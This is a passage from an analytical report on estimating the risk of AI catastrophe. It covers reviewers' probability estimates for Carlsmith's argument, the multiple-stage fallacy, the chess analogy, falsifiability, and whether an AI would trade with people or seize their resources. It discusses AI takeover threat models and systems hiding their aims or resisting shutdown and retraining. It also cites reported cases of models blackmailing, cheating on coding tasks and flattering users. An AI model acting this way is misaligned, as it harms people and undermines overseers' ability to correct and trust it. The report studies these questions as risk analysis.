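| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
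| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 1.7% (first five) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Wallace and the software engineer both reached 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that powerful enough systems would exist by 2070, but thought they would very probably do great damage if somebody built and deployed unsafe ones. The engineer expected the systems to exist, but thought early warnings would let people prevent the damage. If each had used the other's value for the premise they doubted most, Wallace's product would have been about 15% and the engineer's about 22%.

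Others doubted different premises. Garfinkel thought developers might find it fairly easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner expected people to use other AI systems to bring a dangerous one under control, and thought that a system that escaped control might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Combining the lowest value in each column gives less than 0.01%, far below any reviewer's total in the table. This is a mistake because it accepts each critic's doubts but ignores what the same critic concedes about other premises.

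The last two columns mostly agree, presumably because the reviewers got their totals by multiplying. If so, the agreement doesn't independently check the totals. Garfinkel, for example, gave 0.4% because his values implied it, but he wrote in a comment on the reviews that he was surprised the number was so small. He would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, and thought the number of premises might have biased him downwards.

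Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, is the clear exception. His values multiply to about 44%, but he stated 65% and attributed the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. The survey asked for the probability of catastrophe in scenarios where all six premises hold, so other routes to catastrophe should not explain the difference. His values would not have to change much to close the gap. If he kept 77% for the first premise, raising the average of the other five from 89% to about 97% would give 65%.

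Soares got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% when he quickly gave values to all six premises. He thought both figures were too low. Splitting the argument into more premises may have lowered his estimate a little, but it can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, who got about 5% from either version.

### The superforecasters' review

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters to review the same report. They made their first estimates alone, then discussed them, and could revise them in a final round in May 2023. The table compares the medians from that round with Carlsmith's values. The last column shows what his total of 5.1% would become if he replaced only his value for that row's premise with theirs.

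| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, and adopting all three of their values would have doubled his total to 10.3%. Their low estimate comes from what they expect to happen after dangerous systems are built. Their 5% for disempowerment matters most, since it would cut his total by a factor of eight. It is also a strong claim, because it means that even after power-seeking AI systems had done more than a trillion dollars of damage, people would still stop them 19 times out of 20.

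Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their stated totals was 1%. A gap like this can arise even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, because the product of the median steps need not equal the median total. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't establish another case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three people judge two steps. Ann gives them 20% and 80%, Ben gives them 80% and 20%, and Carla gives both 20%. Their totals are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each step is 20%, and these multiply to 4%. If Carla had given both steps 80%, the medians would have multiplied to 64%, and the median total would still have been 16%. Checking whether a forecaster was inconsistent requires that person's individual answers.

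The superforecasters also answered a broader question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most things people can. They gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these figures gives 2.4%, ignoring for the moment that they are medians too. This is consistent with their 1%, because the question covers another 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's premises to hold. It is harder to explain why they gave AGI only 40% but gave Carlsmith's first premise 80%. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

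He lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, because whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

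Carlsmith himself saw the weakness in the first of these reasons. Good forecasters may be better than others at weighing the considerations, and that skill might not show up in what they write. He also said that if higher numbers from them would have raised his estimate, their lower numbers had to reduce it. The more confidently someone expected the lower numbers, the smaller that reduction should be. For example, someone at 10% might have thought it 75% likely that the superforecasters would come out lower, and might have planned to move to 16% if they came out higher. Lower numbers should then move that person to 8%, because 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%.

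### Experiments on splitting

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was responsible. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch on average. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

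*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a 1994 study, tested three explanations for this. People may not think of causes that aren't on the page, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The study found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes made it worse.

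In the same year, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account, called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than a rival description B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

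If someone breaks A into A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts of an event brings to mind possibilities that the original description did not, so the event seems more likely. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the share of deaths in the United States due to natural causes. Those who judged natural causes as a whole estimated 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

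These experiments split an event into alternatives, while Carlsmith's six premises must all hold for catastrophe to happen. But catastrophe is avoided if any one of them fails, so a list of the premises is also a list of six ways to avoid it. If naming those ways makes avoiding catastrophe seem more likely, the list will lower the estimate, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Listing many routes to catastrophe should raise the estimate.

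The effect is sometimes small and can reverse. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when it was split in two, but that adding detail to the whole tree made little difference. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that the choice of examples also matters. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The unusual examples probably drew attention away from common ones, such as heart disease. None of these experiments measured how people judge a long series of conditional claims about the future, so they don't provide a correction factor for an estimate like Carlsmith's.

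### What to do about a gap

The reader should write down the direct estimate before multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because the product is hard to forget once seen. Both figures should concern the same event, with the same deadline and definition of catastrophe. If the direct estimate includes routes that the steps leave out, the reader should estimate those separately and add them to the product, without counting overlaps twice.

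If a gap remains, the later steps are the best place to look for the cause, because they depend on the most conditions. For the fifth premise, the reader might imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and ask what must have gone wrong. The answer may be a reason to expect the next safeguard to fail too. It also helps to merge some steps and multiply again. If three steps give a very different answer from six, the reader has probably misjudged a condition. But they should change a step's probability only for a reason they can state. Raising every number until the product matches the direct estimate would make the steps useless as a check.

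The direct estimate can also be wrong. If the reader took it from a survey or from friends, and the steps rest on evidence they have examined, the calculated total deserves more weight. The direct estimate deserves more if the steps are mostly guesses and it reflects something the steps leave out. A reader who can't decide can average the two figures, so 4% and 15% become 9.5%, but should keep a record of both, because the reason for the gap affects how far a specialist's objection should move the estimate.

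Suppose a reader's direct estimate is 15%, and an objection halves the probability of one required step, which lowers the calculated total from 4% to 2%. If the direct estimate is higher because it includes routes that don't need this step, the objection affects only the 4%, and the direct estimate should fall to about 13%. If it is higher because the reader set the other steps too low, the objection applies to the whole 15% and should cut it to 7.5%.

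## Testing whether the remaining routes support the estimate

When a specialist refutes a step, people who believe in the danger often answer that catastrophe could still happen another way. That answer is good if their estimate already included the other way. It can also be good if whatever was pushing events towards catastrophe remains and would lead there by a different route.

People who feared AI used to imagine a program rapidly improving itself on a computer in somebody's basement. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Against doom and pause AI* that present systems need far too much hardware and electricity for that, and that anyone who feared catastrophe partly because of this scenario should now fear it less. A commenter agreed that the scenario was out of date, but replied that a race between AI developers could still end in doom.

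Ruling out one route to catastrophe can lower an estimate even when other routes remain. Suppose a reader is sure that somebody will build very capable AI. They give a 30% chance that somebody will build it in a basement, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that a large company will build it, with a 20% risk. Their estimate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20%, or 26%. If the basement route turns out to be impossible, a large company will build the AI instead, and the estimate should fall to 20%. Deleting the basement route without moving its 30% to the company route would give 14%, which is too low because the AI would still be built.

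### Tests for a replacement route

It matters whether the reader had listed the other route, with a probability, before hearing the objection. In the numerical example with three routes, the roboticist's objection lowered the total from 18.5% to 12.9%. Suppose the reader then thinks of a fourth route, independent of the others, with a probability of 8.3% if very capable AI exists. The total returns to 18.5%, and the objection seems to have made no difference. But if 8.3% is right, the original total should have included the fourth route and been 23.6%, so the objection still lowered the estimate by about five points. It would also be an odd coincidence if a forgotten route restored the original total exactly.

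The replacement route also has to avoid the refuted step. Soares's automated laboratory doesn't, because it still needs a working pathogen. The specialist's reason for rejecting the step may also count against routes that avoid it. Xing doubted engineered pathogens on the grounds that a single misplaced piece makes them fail. If that is a good reason, it also counts against other weapons that nobody has built before and that must work the first time.

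It also matters whether anyone with relevant expertise has examined the replacement route. The refuted route probably looked convincing too until a specialist studied it. An unexamined route shouldn't get a higher probability just because no specialist has criticized it yet.

Finally, the replacement has to lead to the same outcome. Another commenter on Gyges's post complained that when people are challenged on their claim that extinction is certain, they retreat to saying that extinction is possible or that a dystopia is probable. The claim about dystopia may well be true, but it isn't a reason to leave the probability of extinction unchanged.

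Optimists should face the same tests when a specialist refutes one of their reasons for expecting survival. Cappelen and colleagues say their list of survival stories puts the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive.

### Objections that affect several routes

In the numerical example, an economist halved the probability that seizing control would serve an AI system better than trade, and the total fell from 18.5% to 14.3%. That calculation changed only the takeover route. Suppose the economist's reason was that people would keep their property, and so would always have something to offer AI systems in trade. People with property also keep some influence over companies and governments, so the reader should lower the probability of gradually losing influence as well, perhaps from 8% to 3%. The total is then

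0.8 × (1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 10.7%.

A different reason could have the opposite effect. If the economist thinks trade with AI systems will be so profitable that people hand over nearly all their work, the gradual route becomes more likely. If the reader raises that route's probability from 8% to 12%, the total is 17.1%. In both cases the economist says that trade is more profitable than conquest, but the totals differ by more than six points. The reader should therefore write the reason down as a general claim and check it against every route.

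### Robustness and shared assumptions

Biologists have a similar problem with their models, all of which simplify nature and are therefore partly false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying several models of the same thing that make different simplifications. If the models all give a similar result, which Levins called a robust theorem, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

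The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea more widely. He thought we have better reason to believe in something if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He also warned that methods can look independent when they aren't. One of his examples was group selection, which is evolution through competition between groups rather than individuals. Many mathematical models implied that it could hardly matter, but in 1978 the biologist Michael Wade showed that they shared assumptions unfavourable to it.

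Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models may reflect only what the models have in common, rather than the world. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply must be true, but Levins assumed that all of them were false. Even a sympathetic account, *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, calls "robustness" perhaps an unfortunate word, because it suggests the result is solid. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* replies to Orzack and Sober that checking for robustness gives "if not confirmation, then something near enough", at least in that field.

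The critics seem right about many lists of ways AI could defeat humanity. Suppose a reader lists five possible weapons, all of which an AI system would have to prepare in secret. The reader gives secret preparation a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is, gives each weapon an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 20%. Five more weapons on the same terms would raise it to about 33%, but adding more could never raise it above 50%. A security expert who showed that people would notice the preparations would rule out all ten at once.

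Survival stories can share a weakness too. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese and note that humanity's prospects depend on whether the holes in different slices are independent. Rivalry between countries, for example, could both prevent a ban on dangerous research and lead governments to skimp on oversight.

Levins's models are also rival descriptions of one process, whereas the routes to catastrophe are different events. The routes' independence therefore makes an estimate harder to refute but doesn't make it high. An estimate based on three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1%, would survive almost any single objection, but it would be only about 0.3%.

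### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy also has a reverse form. Splitting an event into many alternatives and giving each a slightly too high probability makes the event look too likely. Ten independent alternatives at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. If each deserved only 1%, that chance should have been just under 10%. If all ten are versions of one event and would occur together, it should have been 5%.

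People seldom write such sums down. More often they call the case for catastrophe disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* complains about long lists of claims that nobody has organised into a single argument. Calling the case disjunctive doesn't provide evidence for it, because, as a reply in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* points out, anything that depends on a set of true-or-false claims can be written as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements.

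A list of alternatives may also support only one step, as Sotala's four ways of gaining a decisive advantage do. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that an AI able to do science would quickly outperform humans. It calls this claim disjunctive because any one of several advantages would be enough, such as speed, mathematical ability or the use of more hardware. This is a reasonable argument about capability, but the advantages may share an obstacle, since these three would all help less if slow experiments limit the pace of science.

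*AI doom is not only disjunctive* avoids most of these problems by estimating the risk from one project before considering many. For the first project to build artificial general intelligence, it gives a 35% chance that the system has goals that would lead it to take over if it were misaligned. It then gives a 25% chance that the system is not successfully aligned, a 75% chance that it gets access to real-world resources, and an 80% chance that it is powerful enough to succeed, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. The product is 5.25%. But there will probably be many projects, and humanity has to survive all of them, so the post's overall estimate is about 25%.

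If the projects were independent and equally dangerous, six would be enough to exceed 25%. The post's figure is much lower than a large number of projects would suggest because the post assumes that their outcomes are highly correlated and that people will get better at alignment and monitoring. Anyone who uses a long list of future projects to support a high estimate has to say how much the correlation and these improvements reduce the total.

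### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that would make most of this work unnecessary. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare superhuman AI with the chess program Stockfish 17. We would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. They think that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it likewise becomes harder to foresee what they will do but easier to foresee that they will get what they are aiming for.

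Chess ratings show how safe such a prediction can be. In the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

On this basis, the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The same formula gives less than one in a million against Stockfish 14. (titotal added that the real odds against Carlsen might depend more on whether he was drunk.)

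If the comparison to chess holds, a catastrophe scenario is like one possible game, and a specialist who refutes it has shown only that the game won't go that way. Making this argument isn't in itself an evasion, because people can bet on Stockfish without saying how it will win.

But a specialist could still show that there is no way to win. In chess, no player can force checkmate with only a king and a knight. A large enough handicap can also decide the result. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a chess program rated about 3,500, playing without its queen. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should win reliably. Humanity also starts with a material advantage, because it controls the factories, armies and power stations.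 A defender of the argument can reply that an AI system may wait until it is strong enough, or that people may give it control of these resources. That may be right, but it depends on the system hiding its aims and on people giving it responsibility, and specialists can dispute both.

The world is also less predictable than a chessboard. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that Anderson and Lawrence argued that the complexity of the environment limits prediction, and therefore intelligence. In a discussion of titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one commenter thought that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive in real life, because life is so much harder than chess. Another replied that when uncertainty is great, intelligence helps only on average over a long time, and may not decide a single struggle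 for world domination. Military historians and people who study chaotic systems have relevant expertise.

### Which premise carries the weight

The comparison assumes that the AI system has a goal and that achieving it would be a disaster for us. In the numerical example, fully accepting the argument would raise the probability of sufficient physical means from 30% to 100%. The total would still be only 38%, because the system might not have conflicting goals or might do better by trading. The next table shows what happens to the other specialists' objections.

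| Objection | Fall in the total, with physical means at 30% | Fall in the total, with physical means at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals: 50% to 10% | 6.7 points | 22.4 points |
| Seizing control pays better than trade: 80% to 40% | 4.2 points | 14.0 points |

So the argument makes the estimate less sensitive to objections to particular scenarios, but more than three times as sensitive to objections about the system's goals. Machine-learning researchers, economists and philosophers can all dispute the premise about those goals.

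Svarc argues that to expect destruction, one has to believe that for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the system's best option even if doing so destroys humanity. Many goals are easier to achieve with some power, but we can't infer from this how much power a system would seek, or what it would give up to get it. For example, a father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. Svarc also asks for a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly refuse to predict the exact mechanism, but the chess comparison doesn't support their claims about an AI's goals, because we already know that Stockfish is trying to win.

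AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the related worry that "goal-directed" is vague. A system may pursue goals well enough to be useful to a business, but not so single-mindedly that it would try to control everything.

### The charge that the claim is untestable

If nobody can predict the path to catastrophe, it is hard to say what we should see before it happens. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of endangering the world with their work, so they have an interest in the answer. They say a theory of how training shapes AI systems should make predictions about the systems we already have, and that one that makes predictions only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

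They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everybody. The cookies don't rule that out, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that AI systems as capable as those of 2025 would be easy to make friendly, and then declared that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

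Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an episode in which ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic. They say we would expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all distinctly human. This disagreement about what the theory predicts weakens the charge that it predicts nothing. Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems to be caught plotting against us, and that this rarely if ever happened. The theory is testable if that counts as evidence against it.

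The same evidence creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that friendly behaviour reveals little about a system trained to seem friendly. Suppose a reader thinks AI systems are as likely to have alien drives as not, and expects serious misbehaviour within a year with 90% probability if they do and 60% if they don't. Seeing such misbehaviour raises the probability of alien drives from 50% to 60%. A year without it would have lowered the probability to 20%. Anyone who counts the misbehaviour as evidence for alien drives therefore has to accept that its absence would have been evidence against them.

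A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts. One could also reply that two theories can agree about everything observed so far and still disagree about what comes next. If two engineers agree that a bridge will carry cars but disagree about whether it will carry a train, watching cars cross won't show which of them is right. Evidence that both theories predict equally well can't justify confidence in either. This is as much a problem for the optimistic engineer as for the pessimistic one, and it doesn't show that the pessimist is wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that superhuman AI would kill everyone would need to have reached that figure from theory, or from evidence that the two sides predict differently.

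Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a sharp line between AI systems too weak to resist us and systems too strong to stop. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. If AI systems pass through a similar stage, people can observe problems and correct them, as they did while language models became more controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections made while a system is weak have to keep working once it is strong, and nobody can test that in advance. Experiments can at least show whether corrections to one generation still work in the next, more capable one. Repeated success would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, though not conclusive evidence.

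### What repeated refutations show about the arguer

Gyges infers that people who believe in doom never based their opinions on evidence, because they didn't change their minds when some of their claims were refuted. That doesn't follow if those claims were only a small part of their reasons. But someone whose arguments keep failing becomes a less reliable guide to the arguments nobody has checked.

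Suppose an advocate proposes ten routes. Each route has an 80% chance of surviving a specialist's examination if the advocate is careful, but only a 20% chance if the advocate is careless. The reader initially thinks the advocate is equally likely to be careful or careless. Specialists then examine two routes chosen at random and refute both. The probability that the advocate is careful falls from 50% to about 6%, and the chance that each remaining route would survive examination falls from 50% to about 24%. If the reader had given an unexamined route a 5% probability on the advocate's word, about 2.4% would now be more reasonable.

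The result is different if critics searched all ten routes for weak ones and report only that they refuted at least two. Even a careful advocate would have two or more bad routes 62% of the time, so the probability that the advocate is careful falls only to about 38%. How far it falls therefore depends on how the critics chose their targets and what they found in the other routes.

The reason for the failures also matters. An advocate who has made one mistake in biology and another in economics may know little about either field but still be right about computer security. But if both mistakes came from assuming that every incentive is irresistible, the reader should check the remaining routes for the same assumption and lower the probability of any that rely on it.

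An objection to one route should not change the probability a reader gives to routes they accept for other reasons. A mistake by Yudkowsky and Soares about takeover, for example, doesn't make Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment less likely. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong calls the arguments they have seen on both sides bad, including the comparison of AI training with evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but still thinks that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people specifically design it not to or never build it. Further refutations of the book should hardly change the writer's estimate, which never depended on the book being right.

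## Economists on whether an AI would seize resources

People often confuse two objections from economics. The trade objection is that a capable AI system would gain more from trade and stable property than from taking what people have. The growth objection is that bottlenecks would keep the economy growing too slowly for any system to outgrow everyone else. These objections concern different steps, so someone can accept one without the other. A system might gain more by seizing resources than by trading even if the economy were stagnant, and it might still gain more by trading if the economy doubled every year.

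### Comparative advantage

The trade objection usually starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle depends on opportunity cost, the value of what someone gives up by doing one task instead of another.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied the principle to AI. Suppose that in an hour, some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor stays idle, the total is $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. It therefore makes sense to employ the doctor, although the AI is five times better at the job.

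The argument depends on a shortage that limits AI systems but not people. Smith thinks computing power could be that shortage, because people don't need any to live. A shortage of energy wouldn't meet the condition, because people need energy too. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid jobs were possible. He said the economic danger was that AI would use so much land and energy that too little remained for people. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and labour needed to keep them became more valuable for other purposes, and most of the horses disappeared. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages above subsistence.

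Smith assumes that people own the AI systems, and he expects governments to stop the owners from starving everyone else. These assumptions are reasonable in an essay about jobs, but neither would hold after an AI takeover. The essay therefore gives little reason to think that an AI wouldn't benefit from taking over.

### When taking pays better than trading

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished in 2024, Yudkowsky responds to the hope that humans could trade with a superintelligence. He accepts the principle that trade can benefit both sides and gives an example. One country needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while another needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, they work 26 and 50 hours respectively. If the faster country instead makes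 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hotdogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, and each still has 30 of both.

Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes both countries go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Suppose a person's output is worth 5 a day to an AI system, and the land and energy that sustain the person would yield the system 50. Trade gains the system up to 5, so it is better than leaving the person idle. But taking the land and energy is better than trade unless doing so costs more than 45.

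Economics establishes that gains from trade exist as long as both parties survive and keep what they own, but not that the cost of taking exceeds 45. That cost depends on who would resist or punish the seizure and how strong they are compared with the system. An economist may know a lot about how people have deterred one another from taking, but the relative strength of people and future AI systems is not mainly an economic question.

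Yudkowsky was chiefly answering people who say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that being rich doesn't make someone give $77 to a cause that doesn't interest him. He is right, but so small a gain also justifies very little risk. A system that already had the rest of the Sun's output, and would lose it all if an attack on humanity failed, should attack only if the chance of failure was below about one in two billion. A system that strong may well face no greater risk than that. A system still confined to the Earth faces much more risk, but it also has much more to gain, because it can reach no other resources.

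### Who would make theft expensive

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. It gains most by stealing the zinc unpunished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being penalized. If people can credibly threaten the penalty, it buys the zinc.

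Thompson then assumes that humanity has less power. If people can't punish the system but can move to a rival system's territory, heavy theft drives them away and reduces the first system's future income. If they have nowhere to go, a patient system still takes only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing. If the system has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly threaten to punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted.

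Except for the threat of punishment, these protections work only if the system wants what people produce. In the example with 5 and 50, people who stop working withhold the 5, but the system wants the 50. A patient ruler has a reason to keep its subjects productive if nothing more productive could use their land. Thompson also counts some outcomes as avoiding catastrophe that this report defines as AI catastrophes. He describes the patient system as a "rational autocrat", and humanity would have lost control of its future if such an autocrat ruled permanently.

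*The case for AI property rights*, an online essay, gives a reason AI systems might not seize people's property even if human labour were worthless. Its example is Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states don't seize it, though they could win a war or change the constitution. According to the essay, the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that held property would have the same reason not to rob people, since each would fear being next.

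The author concedes that the argument fails if one system is so far ahead that it needs no economy, or if AI systems coordinate well enough to rob people without threatening one another. AI systems might also settle on a rule that protects only their own property. Owners have often taken land from outsiders while respecting one another's property rights, as American settlers did. The author answers that expelling the Cherokees and other tribes badly harmed the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars with them got worse. That may be true, but the expulsions happened, and the settlers kept their property rights.

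### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal change that would make trade the better option. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is a philosopher who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*. They argue that current law sets people and misaligned AI systems against each other. A company will switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to disable it. Each side does best by attacking first, though both would be better off at peace.

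Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to attack would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after an attack. They would let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that people and AI systems could make many small bargains. In their model, a side that attacks while the other doesn't gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each round of trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds a side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack.

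Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would in general only increase the number of rounds needed. But discounting can also make trade the worse option however long it lasts. If the system values each round a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. For weekly rounds, that is a discount rate of about 3% a year. A risk that trade will break down has a similar effect. With a 0.1% chance of a breakdown after each round, the expected total is only 3,000. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and other numbers would favour trade more, but the result clearly depends on the system being patient and on human labour remaining useful for a long time.

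The proposal also gives AI systems something to lose. The system in the earlier example can earn 5 a day from a person by trade or 50 by seizure. If a failed seizure yields nothing and the system has no other income, seizure is the better bet unless it is more than 90% likely to fail. If the system also earns 1,000 a day from other property, and would lose that income after a failed attempt, a 4.3% chance of failure is enough to deter it.

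Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But neither side in these cases could cheaply replace everything the other produced.

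Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal to give AI systems rights has limits. A system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, but a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They expect rights to help only with systems that are strong enough to threaten humanity but not so powerful that they would lose almost nothing in a war. Even then, peace depends on both sides expecting it, because the best response for a side that expects an attack is to attack first.

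### How far the trade objection should move the estimate

In the invented example, an economist's objection lowered the probability that an AI would gain more by seizing control than by trading from 80% to 40%, and the total probability of catastrophe fell from 18.5% to 14.3%. That calculation assumes the economist's reasons apply equally to AI systems with and without the physical means to win. Many of the reasons for expecting trade, such as the threat of penalties and the losses a war would bring, apply more strongly to systems without those means, because people could punish or defeat them.

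Suppose the economist has shown only that systems too weak to win would do better by trading. The probability that seizing control pays may still fall from 80% to 40%. But in most of the cases this removes, an attack would have failed anyway, so the probability that a system has sufficient physical means, given that seizing control pays, rises from 30% to 60%. Since 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.8 × 0.3, the probability of a takeover is unchanged and the total stays at 18.5%.

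Going below 14.3% requires a reason that also applies to a system able to defeat humanity. The best candidate seems to be enforcement by rival AI systems. A reader convinced that many systems of similar strength would defend human property might lower the probability of the step to 10%, which gives a total of 11.1%. Some of the evidence for this would have to come from outside economics, because it depends on whether one developer gets far ahead and how well AI systems can conspire. Even completely refuting the step would leave a total of 10.1%, unless the refutation also made the other routes less likely.

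The objection hardly affects misuse or seizures of power by people, because neither needs an AI system that prefers conquest to trade.

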